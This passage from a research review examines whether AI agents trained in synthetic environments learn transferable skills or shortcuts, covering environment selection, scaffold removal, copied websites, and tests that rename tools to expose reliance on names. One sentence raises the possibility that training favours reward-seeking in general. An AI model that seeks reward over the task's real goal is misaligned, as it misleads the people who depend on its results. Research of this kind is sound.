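| All available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| Random, balanced by category | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| Chosen by the rule | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| Chosen by the rule, with staged training | 30 | 22.1 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 20.7 |

Training the smaller model on all 170 environments slightly lowered its multi-turn score, while training it on the selected 30 raised it. Random sets lowered the score for both model sizes, so using fewer environments was not enough to raise it. Removing the conflict term from the selection rule gave a set of 34 environments, and the smaller model's scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8. Removing the redundancy term instead gave a set of 41, and the scores fell to 18.6 and 11.0. The original selection also worked better than a random one for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

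The scores also depended on which features the researchers compared when choosing varied environments. Agents can learn much the same thing from two environments with different stories, and picking 30 environments with dissimilar written descriptions gave scores of only 16.3 and 8.3. Picking 30 with dissimilar code gave 18.6 and 9.9.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. The list of 72 abilities came from all 200 environments, including the 30 in the test, so the rule favoured sets that covered abilities the test would need. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which a plain set of 60 environments reached 36.4% on what the paper describes as the same held-out environments. The selected set had the same 256 samples per environment but scored much lower. Unless the experiments were scored differently, simply using 60 environments worked better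 than the selection.

### Removing help in stages

Selection does not help if the model fails every attempt in an environment. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 failures of the smaller model and found that it mainly misread the images or misunderstood how its actions would change the environment. They therefore gave it scaffolds and gradually took them away.

At the start, the model gets a text description of the image, the key facts about the current state, hints about what to look at, and the full rules. The program removes these aids one at a time, in that order, until only the image and the basic task description remain. Within each stage, it makes the puzzles larger as the model improves. When the model succeeds at the target size, the program removes the next aid and returns to small puzzles. Some practice still uses earlier stages, to limit forgetting and avoid abrupt changes.

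Scaffolds can encourage a shortcut. A model that reads a text description of an image doesn't need to learn to read the image itself, and would fail without the text. Once the text is removed during training, this shortcut no longer earns reward, but the model can still build on its earlier success.

With the selected environments, the full schedule raised the smaller model's held-out multi-turn score from 12.2 to 16.8. Increasing puzzle size alone raised it to 14.1, and removing scaffolds alone raised it to 15.3. The adaptive difficulty method from Zeng and colleagues reached 13.7 with the same environments and amount of training. The full schedule added only 1.1 points on single-turn tasks, so it mainly helped on multi-turn tasks.

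### What the added variety leaves unchanged

These studies use "environment" for rather different things, and each collection keeps some features constant.

| Study | What differs between environments | What most or all environments share | Was total training equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Problem type and answer checker | A text question with one final answer | Identical set-up |
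| Dong and colleagues | Data, tools and tasks | Tool calls, and one model that generated the tasks | Not stated |
| Song and colleagues | Data, tools and rules | Tool calls to generated Python programs | No, data grew with the number |
| Xu and colleagues | Data, tools and business area | Tool calls through one standard | Not stated |
| Zhu and colleagues | Puzzle, game and type of reasoning | Small puzzles and games shown as images | Yes, then equal per environment |

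Adding more environments can fail to remove a shortcut that relies on a feature they all share. EnvScaler's fine-tuning data, for example, came from 140 varied environments, but the agent always had the kinds of tool it needed. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's success rate on ordinary multi-turn BFCL tasks rose from 32.0% to 47.0%, while its success rate on tasks where a necessary function was missing at first went from 33.5% to 33.0%. Song and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such cases in training. The agent may have learned to assume that a suitable tool was available, or it may have had no practice at noticing a missing one.

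The evidence that varied environments help by covering more of the abilities that tests require is stronger than the evidence that they help by removing shortcuts. Practice with grids helped on another grid task, and selecting for a wide range of abilities helped on tests that used those abilities. The main evidence against a narrow version of the coverage explanation is EnvScaler's similarity test, in which training still transferred to unfamiliar topics. But none of these studies identified a shortcut, varied the number of environments and then checked whether the agent still used the shortcut. Even if variety did remove shortcuts tied to single environments, it could favour seeking reward in general, as van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts.

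A direct test could use mock shops that differ in products, page design and tools. One group of agents would train in 5, 50 or 500 shops where the right product always came first. A second group would train in the same numbers of shops, but in some of them the right product would be further down the list. All agents would get the same amount of practice, then shop in a new shop where the first result was wrong. If only the second group succeeded, breaking the link between position and reward would matter more than the number of shops. If first-group agents trained in 500 shops also succeeded, variety in other features would have been enough to teach them to compare products.

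## The case that synthetic environments already teach transferable skills

Nobody has run that comparison between mock shops, but there is plenty of less direct evidence. Developers have trained agents in synthetic environments and then tested them on live websites and unfamiliar software, where scores usually rose. These results cannot show which rules the agents learned, but they do ease the practical worry about shortcuts. If an agent improves in places it has never seen, the useful skills it gained outweigh the harm from any shortcuts it learned.

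Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that training does not need perfectly realistic environments, only experience that is varied, informative and accurate about the effects of actions. CoreCraft's gains on outside benchmarks are also consistent with this idea. How much such gains prove depends on how closely the training environment resembles the test, which varies greatly between studies.

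### Copies of the sites in the test

*Fara-1.5* has the synthetic sites that most closely resemble real ones. It copies four of the 15 sites in WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. A coding agent wrote each copy with a working database, and people reviewed it over several rounds. The copies have each site's main features and consistent data, but their layouts differ somewhat from the originals, and the live sites also have advertisements, delays and changing content.

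GPT-5.4 then carried out tasks in the copies. The developers kept the attempts that passed checks for correctness, efficiency and whether the model asked the user before irreversible steps. They fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on these attempts. The table gives percentage success rates on the live sites.

| Training data | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
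|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little data from unrelated sites | 87.5 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| The same, plus attempts in the four copies | 92.5 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Full Fara1.5-9B training | 96.7 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.8 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 tasks, so the ten-point gain is about 15 more tasks solved. If each model tried each task once, the sampling error in the difference would be roughly five points. Scores rose on all four sites, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance.

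The first model's training data only taught it to work in the harness, so the second model had more training overall as well as training on copies of the test sites. Training a third model on an equal number of attempts in copies of other sites would have shown how much of the gain depended on copying the test sites.

Without that model, the experiment mainly measures how faithful the copies are. An agent that memorised where GitHub puts a particular menu would score higher in this experiment but gain nothing on a site with a different design. The result does show that the agent did not depend on the copies being free of advertisements and delays. The last row of the table is weaker evidence about synthetic environments, because they supplied only about an eighth of Fara1.5's training data, while general web trajectories supplied 60%.

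Synthetic copies can also be faithful enough for testing agents. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a system called ShopArena to build synthetic twins of live online shops, and found that agents' success rates on the twins closely tracked their rates on the originals. But skills learned on a twin might not carry over to the original, because a twin can be just as hard and still contain a regularity that training would reward.

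### Experience written by a language model

Chen and colleagues go further and train agents without a working environment. In their system, DreamGym, a language model simulates the environment. It takes in the task, the agent's latest action, the history so far and similar past examples, then reasons about what would happen and generates the next observation. It also determines whether the agent has succeeded, and generates new versions of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

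The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in the real benchmark environments, meaning the actual WebShop, ALFWorld or WebArena-Lite (a smaller version of WebArena) program, not a live service. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO. A transition is one action and its result.

| Practice during reinforcement learning | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
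|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Model-written experience | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| Model-written experience, then the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models and a second training algorithm. Agents trained on model-written experience plus 5,000 real transitions beat those trained on 80,000 real transitions in 15 of 18 cases. Without the real transitions, agents did worse in ALFWorld in all six cases, by two to nine points. They may have learned mostly useful behaviour from the written experience, along with some errors about how ALFWorld works, which a little real practice then corrected.

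The zero in the table needs a qualification, because the model that generated the experience was trained on recorded trajectories from the real environments. The agent was therefore again practising in an imitation of the environments it was tested in. The paper's text gives WebArena success rates above 30% after purely synthetic training, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.

A further experiment tested the agents outside their training environments. Agents trained for WebShop did better on WebArena than models fine-tuned directly on WebArena, and the same held in the other direction. But performance dropped sharply when agents trained for either web environment were tested on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

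### Websites that training left out

Chae, Park and Ritter's *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) provides a better test of transfer to unknown sites. Their system, VeriEnv, also copies real websites, but they excluded every site that overlapped with their tests.

A coding agent receives screenshots of a site and writes a working copy with its own database. It then tests the copy in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. On average, this takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site. The coding agent also writes a programming interface to the database, which the agent in training never sees.

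VeriEnv checks success through that interface. For example, one task on a copied apartment-listing site is to find the name and price of the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. A short program runs the same search through the interface, which confirms that the task is possible and provides the answer the agent must give, so no language model has to judge the attempt.

Chae and colleagues had two small models attempt tasks in 97 copied websites, then fine-tuned each model on its successful attempts. They compared this with training on the Agent Data Protocol, a merged collection of existing agent training data. Success rates are in percent.

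| Model | Training | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.88 | 13.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agent Data Protocol | 6.06 | 11.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriEnv | 13.94 | 20.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 3.03 | 11.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Agent Data Protocol | 9.09 | 24.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | VeriEnv | 12.73 | 24.55 |

Online-Mind2Web uses live websites, and the researchers could run 220 of its tasks without the sites blocking the agent. The gains of 7.3 and 13.2 points on these tasks are therefore evidence that practice on copied sites helps on live sites the agent has not seen. The two models learned from their own attempts, so a stronger model's recorded behaviour cannot explain the improvement, though it might for Fara-1.5. For Llama, however, training on the existing data worked almost as well on Online-Mind2Web. Chae and colleagues attribute this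 to overlap between that data and the benchmark.

The models may have learned quite basic skills. Their success rates started at 3% to 13%, and the researchers attribute much of the improvement to more consistent reasoning and action formats. A model that stops producing malformed actions will do better on any website, even if it has not learned to navigate one. The WebArena-Lite percentages are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, which would make the gains 10 and 16 tasks.

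The fixed program that checked the attempts also made errors. Four graduate students reviewed a sample and judged its verdict correct for 76% of tasks. Most errors arose because resetting a site's database changed its contents, so the stored answer no longer matched. These errors could have removed good attempts from the training data or let bad ones in, but the models still improved.

### Recorded pages and invented ones

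In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) compared copies of real websites with invented sites for training agents. To make the copies, they recorded the traffic between a browser and a real website during one visit and replayed it offline, so the agent saw genuine pages. A coding agent invented the other sites, each built around a skill such as choosing a date and given a random subject and visual style.

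The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives only screenshots and the page address. DeepShop contains shopping tasks, and WebTailBench contains less common web tasks. All three benchmarks use live sites.

| Training sites | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Recorded | 35.3 | 35.8 | 30.2 |
| Invented | 39.2 | 34.2 | 33.5 |

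Agents trained on invented sites did better on two of the three benchmarks than agents trained on recordings of real sites. A recording looks exactly like the original, but it covers only part of the site and cannot respond to everything an agent might do. An invented site can store the contents of a shopping basket. This suggests that how a site behaves matters more for training than whether its pages are real.

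The comparison has some weaknesses. The scores for invented sites are identical to those of the final model, which the paper elsewhere describes as trained on 10,000 tasks of each kind, so those scores may reflect mixed training. Kar and colleagues also chose the skills for their invented sites by studying attempts at Online-Mind2Web, which gave them an advantage on that benchmark but cannot explain the similar gains on the other two. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model, apparently on live sites, though reinforcement learning also helped models that skipped this stage.

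Kar and colleagues say that a gap remains between their invented sites and real ones, and they expect stronger models to narrow it by producing more faithful and more varied designs.

### From generated computers to desktop software

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Agent World Model in the Wild*. They trained agents on generated personal computers and tested them on eight outside benchmarks. Each computer belongs to one of 36 invented people and contains files, messages and web accounts that build up from day to day. A language model wrote most of this, but the 15 websites on each computer are copies of real ones, including Amazon and GitHub.

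Every task requires a browser, a command line and other software services. In one, the agent acts as a technician's assistant and must write a script that ranks surge protectors from three documents, then add the best one to the shopping cart on a copy of Amazon. Two products have the same specifications, so the agent must use the photographs to find the one with a white body and a digital display. It must then write a note and message a colleague.

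Wang and colleagues first trained two Qwen models to imitate about 100 attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on 208 tasks. One model has 4 billion parameters and the other has 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The table gives scores out of 100, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | What the tasks involve | Smaller model | Change | Larger model | Change |
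|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 26.4 → 45.7 | +19.3 | 69.6 → 80.8 | +11.2 |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 30.1 → 39.8 | +9.7 | 53.5 → 67.3 | +13.7 |
| QwenClawBench | Personal assistance with files and commands | 44.1 → 48.4 | +4.3 | 57.9 → 61.4 | +3.6 |
| ClawEval | Personal assistance across several services | 26.7 → 36.7 | +10.0 | 38.0 → 54.7 | +16.7 |
| CUA-Gym | Synthetic web and desktop tasks | 21.4 → 37.4 | +16.0 | 53.7 → 66.0 | +12.2 |
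| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop applications | 18.2 → 22.5 | +4.3 | 33.2 → 49.2 | +16.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Longer desktop workflows | 0.9 → 1.0 | +0.2 | 13.2 → 21.7 | +8.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Difficult computer tasks | 7.0 → 9.0 | +2.0 | 23.6 → 26.3 | +2.7 |
| Average | | 21.8 → 30.0 | +8.2 | 42.8 → 53.4 | +10.6 |

All 16 scores rose. The larger model's gain on OSWorld-Verified is especially relevant because Wang and colleagues' training worlds did not include OSWorld's desktop tasks, so the gain shows transfer to OSWorld. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score of 48.9 for an eight-billion-parameter model, but that model trained on about 3,000 tasks within OSWorld itself, so its score shows what practice in the test environment can achieve.

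Training and testing both used OpenCode, an open-source harness that gives a model a command line, file tools and access to other software. Reinforcement learning also used the same system prompt as the tests. The original models were tested in OpenCode too, but the trained models had practised with it, which probably explains some of their gain. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for malformed tool calls from the reward, the larger model's WebArena score fell from 67.3 to 58.9 and its OSWorld-Verified score from 49.2 to 40.8. Testing the original and trained models in a different harness would show how much of the improvement depends on OpenCode.

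Another result is evidence against shortcuts being a major problem. On 33 new tasks from the generated computers, the larger model succeeded 5.7% of the time at first, 37.3% after imitation and 36.0% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore added no improvement on the kind of computer used for training, but it raised the net number of extra tasks solved on the outside benchmarks from 93 to 129. Training that mainly strengthened a local shortcut would be expected to improve results on the generated computers and not on the outside benchmarks.

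These gains depended on careful checking of the tasks. Before accepting a task, the researchers required three graders to agree on all six trial attempts: a program, a language model reading the evidence, and an agent inspecting the computer. When they fine-tuned the smaller model on data produced with all the checks, its average on three outside benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 35.3. When they dropped the agreement requirement, it fell slightly below the original model's score, to 28.8. Training in a synthetic world with an unreliable grader can therefore bring no overall improvement, although VeriEnv's models improved despite frequent checking errors.

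### Results on paid freelance work

The benchmarks so far are collections of test tasks, most of them on copied sites or in controlled software. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

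Such a rise in 13 months would be hard to explain if training mostly produced agents that fail outside their practice environments. But it does not show how much synthetic environments contributed, because the mix of data and environments behind Claude Fable 5.2 is not public. The improvement could have come from larger models, better pretraining, real work data or all of these. Still, the index shows that whatever shortcuts current training produces have not prevented rapid progress on real projects.

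### What average gains can hide

An agent can improve on average while a shortcut makes it worse at some tasks. Suppose a shopping agent completes half of all live tasks before training. Afterwards, it completes 80% of those where the first search result is right and 20% of the rest. If the first result is right in 70% of tasks, the average rises from 50% to 62%, and a developer who saw only that figure could miss the loss. Tests that alter a familiar page, covered in a later section, are better at exposing it.

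Several of the published averages also hide weak results on the hardest tasks, though shortcuts are not necessarily the cause. After VeriEnv training, Qwen3-4B improved on Online-Mind2Web overall, but its success rate on the hard tasks fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. There were few such tasks, so the drop may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues sorted their outside tasks into quarters by difficulty and found that the larger model gained 19.9 and 12.2 points in the middle two quarters, but made no clear gain in the hardest. Training in generated environments seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks that GLM-5.2, the model it imitated, could already do, without enabling it to do tasks that GLM-5.2 could not.

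The average can also combine the effects of different kinds of training. When the larger model was trained with reinforcement learning without imitation first, its average over the eight benchmarks still rose from 42.8 to 48.1. Its score on live websites fell from 69.6 to 66.3, while its score on CUA-Gym, which is itself synthetic, rose from 53.7 to 68.3. The fall is small enough to be noise, but the contrast is what one would expect if some of the learning suited synthetic environments better than live websites.

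The larger model's shift away from the graphical interface deserves more attention than any of these scores. Graphical actions, such as clicking and typing, fell from 16.3% of its tool calls before training to 1.6% after, compared with 13.6% for GLM-5.2. The rules for generating tasks may have encouraged this, because every task had to require a script or command-line program. Using commands is often faster and more reliable than clicking, so the shift may be an improvement, but it depends on having a command line. At least seven of the eight benchmarks provided one, so their average doesn't show how well the trained agent would do in software that has only a graphical interface.

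## Do agents learn what a tool does or what it is called?

Wang and colleagues' agent came to rely on a command line, which many computers provide. An agent can also rely on something more arbitrary, such as the word a mock shop uses for pressing a button. It may have learned that "click" opens a product page, or only that "click" tends to come next. Its score is the same either way as long as the command keeps its name.

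In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) change the names of tools to test whether agents have learned what a tool does or what it is called. They call their test PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation).

### How the renaming test works

PIPE places a layer of software between the agent and the environment. It rewrites the action names in everything the agent reads, and it translates the agent's commands back before the environment receives them. The tasks, the effects of each action and the written descriptions stay the same. An agent that uses an old name gets an error message.

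Each environment has two versions in which the tools are renamed. One uses synonyms, so "take" becomes "grab" and "heat" becomes "warm". The other uses meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. The symbols are a stricter test of whether an agent uses the tool descriptions, because it can guess what "warm" does from ordinary English but has to read the description to find out what z1 does.

Some of the changes affect the format of the agent's output rather than its tools. In one version of ALFWorld, the label "ACTION" in front of each command becomes "MOVE", while the household commands keep their names. A drop in performance on this version shows that the agent depends on the interface, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent knows what a tool does.

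The study covers 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from AgentGym. Both collections include WebShop and ALFWorld. On AgentBench, Gu and colleagues tested two existing families of fine-tuned models, AgentLM and Agent-FLAN, along with three OpenAI models. On AgentGym, they fine-tuned four open models and tested each one before and after.

### The collapse on WebShop

AgentBench's WebShop has only two actions to rename. "Search" becomes "query" or z1, and "click" becomes "select" or z2. The table gives average rewards out of 100.

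| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

AgentLM-14B had the highest score with the original names but lost nearly all of it when two words were replaced with synonyms. The three OpenAI models did about as well or better with the synonyms, so the change did not make shopping much harder in general. The results with symbols are weaker evidence, because GPT-5 mini's score also dropped sharply.

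AgentLM is a set of Llama 2 models trained to imitate trajectories from AgentBench's own environments. Gu and colleagues did not test Llama 2 before this training, so their comparison cannot show how much of the fragility already existed. AgentLM's fragility varied between environments. When synonyms replaced the labels for database commands, AgentLM-70B's score fell from 42 to 2, while the scores of the two smaller models held steady or improved.

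Agent-FLAN's developers tried to separate learning a format from learning to reason, and its average score changed by less than three points in the other five AgentBench environments. Its training may explain this stability, but Gu and colleagues did not test that, and its original scores of 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on questions about a knowledge graph had little room to fall.

### The agent that kept clicking

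In one failed attempt from AgentGym's WebShop, such an agent had to buy a men's dress shirt, and its instructions listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. To choose the shirt's options, the agent issued "click" with the option "delft". The environment replied that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press" instead. The agent then issued "click" again with the size.

The agent had a sensible plan and the error message included the right word, so it didn't fail because it lacked skill or information. An agent in ALFWorld made the same mistake, using "go to" after the command had been changed to "navigate to".

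In SciWorld, the four fine-tuned models used old names an average of 3.7 to 14.3 times per task, compared with at most 0.15 times before fine-tuning. A synonym can be harder for a trained agent to adapt to than a symbol. In WebShop, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B used old names about four times per task with synonyms but only 0.09 times with symbols, and it scored 50.6 with synonyms compared with 75.0 with symbols. The model may have reverted to "click" because "press" is close to it in meaning, while z2 is not.

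Continued use of the old names may not explain every drop in success rate. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B used old names only about 0.3 times per task, yet its success rate fell by 11 points when synonyms replaced them and by 19 points when symbols did.

### How much of the gain survives

A drop after renaming does not mean that training was useless, because the agent may still do better than it would have done without training. The fairest comparison is between trained and untrained models under the same new names:

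$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained, with new names}}{\text{trained} - \text{untrained, with original names}}$$

With the original names, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's WebShop score from 9.6 to 88.9, a gain of 79.3 points. Across the two renamed versions, the untrained model averaged 9.6 and the trained model 82.9, a gain of 73.3 points, or about 92% of the gain with the original names.

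In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B gained 26.1 points with the original names (from 60.1 to 86.2) and 10.3 points with the new ones (from 53.0 to 63.3), or about 39% as much.

In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55.0 with the original names, but lowered its average with new names from 47 (scores of 49 and 45) to 40 (44 and 36). A developer who tested only the original names would have missed this decline.

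The next table gives the gain from fine-tuning for all four models, first with the original names and then averaged over the two renamed versions.

| Model | WebShop | SciWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 57.4 → 49.0 | 33.9 → 10.3 | 23.0 → 1.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 70.5 → 64.2 | 46.0 → 21.1 | 23.5 → −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 → 68.6 | 26.1 → 10.3 | 5.0 → −12.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 → 73.3 | 26.6 → 9.2 | 4.5 → −7.0 |

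The pattern depends far more on the environment than on the model. All four models kept at least 85% of their gain in WebShop and less than half in SciWorld. In ALFWorld, three of the four ended up below their untrained versions. With 200 tasks and two renamings, each of these ALFWorld differences has a sampling error of roughly four or five points, so Qwen3-14B's loss alone could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the losses overall, because the models agree.

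The WebShop results are the opposite of AgentLM's, although the shop is nearly the same. The starting models, training data, synonyms and prompts all differed, so the cause is unclear. But imitating trajectories in WebShop evidently doesn't always make an agent depend on names.

Renaming also cannot reveal every kind of harm. With the original names, fine-tuning cut Qwen3-14B's success from 100% to 32% in both AgentGym's maze game and the word game Wordle. The scores with new names were similarly low, so a small drop after renaming does not show whether training damaged the agent in other ways.

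### Interface Reliance

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both the old and the new one work. They gave each action its original name and a synonym, told the agent that either was valid, and counted its calls. For $K$ tasks, with $n_{\text{ori}}^{(k)}$ calls to original names and $n_{\text{syn}}^{(k)}$ calls to synonyms in task $k$, Interface Reliance is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{ori}}^{(k)} + 1}{n_{\text{syn}}^{(k)} + 1}\right)$$

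The score is the geometric mean of the ratios for each task. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. A score of 1 means no overall preference, and a score of 3 means the agent used the original names roughly three times as often.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks, and its calls to original names and synonyms are (9, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 2). Adding one to each count gives ratios of 10/1 = 10, 5/2 = 2.5 and 3/3 = 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 25, or about 2.9. The arithmetic mean would be 4.5, because the first task would dominate it. Agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so a single long attempt can produce a very large ratio, and the geometric mean limits its influence.

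The order of the names in the prompt could also affect the choice, so the researchers ran every test twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, and combined the results.

In SciWorld, the four open models scored between 0.22 and 0.88 before fine-tuning, which means they preferred the synonyms, some slightly and others strongly. After fine-tuning, they scored between 2.65 and 7.69. In Wordle, their scores stayed close to 1. The highest score in the study was 15.5, for the middle-sized AgentLM in AgentBench's ALFWorld, but that test had models choose between the labels "ACTION" and "MOVE" rather than between names for household actions.

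A model can be biased toward a tool's name even if it isn't known to have been trained on trajectories. GPT-3.5 scored 2.72 in a test with Linux commands, where the original names included "bash", a common name for a command line. AgentLM's middle-sized model scored only 1.38 on the same test. How much training changes a model's score is therefore more informative than the score itself.

Interface Reliance measures whether an agent prefers the old tool names when both old and new names work, while the drop after renaming measures how much worse it does when only the new names work. An agent can do well on the first and badly on the second. AgentLM-70B had an Interface Reliance score of 0.93 on WebShop, so it had no preference for the old names, yet it lost about 49 points when they stopped working.

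A score near 1 also has several possible causes. An agent that always used whichever names came first would score 1, because reversing the order cancels its preference. An agent that made hardly any calls would also score near 1, since a task with no calls gives a ratio of 1/1.

### Longer training and larger sets of tools

Longer training first increased the reliance on names and then partly reduced it. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the trajectories used for AgentLM for eight passes through the data (epochs) and tested it after each one. In the database environment, early training raised the score with original names, lowered it with new ones, and increased Interface Reliance. Later, the scores with new names recovered and reliance fell slightly. A developer who stopped when the original score first looked good could have picked a version that relied more on names.

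The recovery was weaker in the Linux environment, where it appeared mainly with symbols. In SciWorld, neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma3-4B closed the gap in eight epochs, so more training does not reliably close it.

Gu and colleagues suggest that when a model must learn many tools from limited data, copying their names may be easier than learning what each one does. They propose splitting long trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on fewer tools. SciWorld has 26 names to learn and ALFWorld has 13, while AgentGym's WebShop has two and its crafting game TextCraft has three. These counts fit the AgentGym results, but AgentLM's largest losses were on AgentBench's WebShop, which also has only two actions. With more tools, an agent also has more new names to look up during the test, which could lower its scores even if it had learned every tool's function in training.

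Almost all of this evidence concerns models trained by imitation. AgentLM is based on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The film and weather environments have 20 tasks each, so one task is worth five points, and the maze and Wordle have 25 each. The evidence is strongest for the four newer models in SciWorld, ALFWorld and AgentGym's WebShop, which have 200 tasks each.

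### Renaming after reinforcement learning

If tool names never change during reinforcement learning, an agent has no reason to read the tools' descriptions once it knows which commands work. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of this. It turned ALFWorld's commands into 13 software tools, trained two small Qwen2.5 models with one set of tools, and tested them with two others.

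The first new set replaced the tool names with synonyms, such as "NavigateTo" for "Go", and renamed the inputs too. The second merged the 13 tools into five. To move to a drawer, for example, the agent had to call "ReceptacleControl" and specify "navigate_to" as the action. Both sets did the same things as the original tools, and the prompt described whichever set the agent was given.

The table gives success rates in percent on 274 household tasks, where agents see only a one-line description of each tool. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken in the same situation.

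| Model | Training | Original tools | Synonyms | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 56.0 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GiGPO | 65.6 | 63.4 | 30.8 |

By the formula above, the larger model kept about 96% of its GRPO gain with synonyms, while the smaller model kept only 23%. Their scores with the original tools were almost the same, so those scores did not reveal this difference. Model size alone does not explain it, because the smaller model kept 87% of its gain after GiGPO.

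Merging the tools hurt performance far more. After GRPO, the larger model scored 2.7%, compared with 13.5% without training. The merged tools were not inherently harder to use, since the untrained model did better with them than with the originals.

The failures also differed from those that Gu and colleagues found. After GiGPO, about 81% of the larger model's calls to the merged tools had an invalid format. In the examples that Kim and colleagues give, it called tools such as "GoTo" and "GoToLocation", which existed in neither set. The model seems to have learned that each kind of action has its own tool, rather than simply memorising the word "Go", and it kept to that pattern even when the prompt described the merged tools.

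### Descriptions that the trained agent ignored

Kim and colleagues also varied how much help the harness gave. The middle version added a list of valid tools at every step, similar to BabyAI's list of valid actions, which the next section discusses. The richest version also explained each tool in detail and reminded the agent what it was carrying.

This help raised the untrained larger model's success rate from 7.4% to 29.0%. After GRPO training without the help, the same model no longer benefited from it, scoring 55.6% in the sparse harness and 55.4% in the rich one. There was still room to improve, because a copy trained in the rich harness from the start reached 77.9%.

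The problem is especially clear in tasks that require the agent to examine an object under a lamp. The rich description of the tool "Use" explains that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes the task. The untrained model succeeded at 18.3% of these tasks, and the copy trained with this explanation succeeded at 86.0%. The copy trained in the sparse harness succeeded at none, even when the test prompt included the explanation, so reinforcement learning can apparently teach an agent to stop using information about what its tools do.

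Agents trained and tested in the rich harness also did better with merged tools. The larger model reached 53.0% after GRPO, compared with 2.7% in the sparse harness. But the agents in the rich harness still had its help during the test, including the list of valid tools, so better learning may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues did not test the sparsely trained agents on merged tools with this help added, which would have separated the effect of training from the effect of help during the test.

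The researchers repeated part of the experiment in WebShop with the smaller model, splitting "Click" into five tools for different kinds of button. After GiGPO training, the split lowered success from 54.7% to 33.5% in the sparse harness, and from 65.3% to 61.9% in one that also displayed the options already selected. The dependence therefore extends beyond household tasks, though the losses in WebShop were smaller.

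### From tool names to whole harnesses

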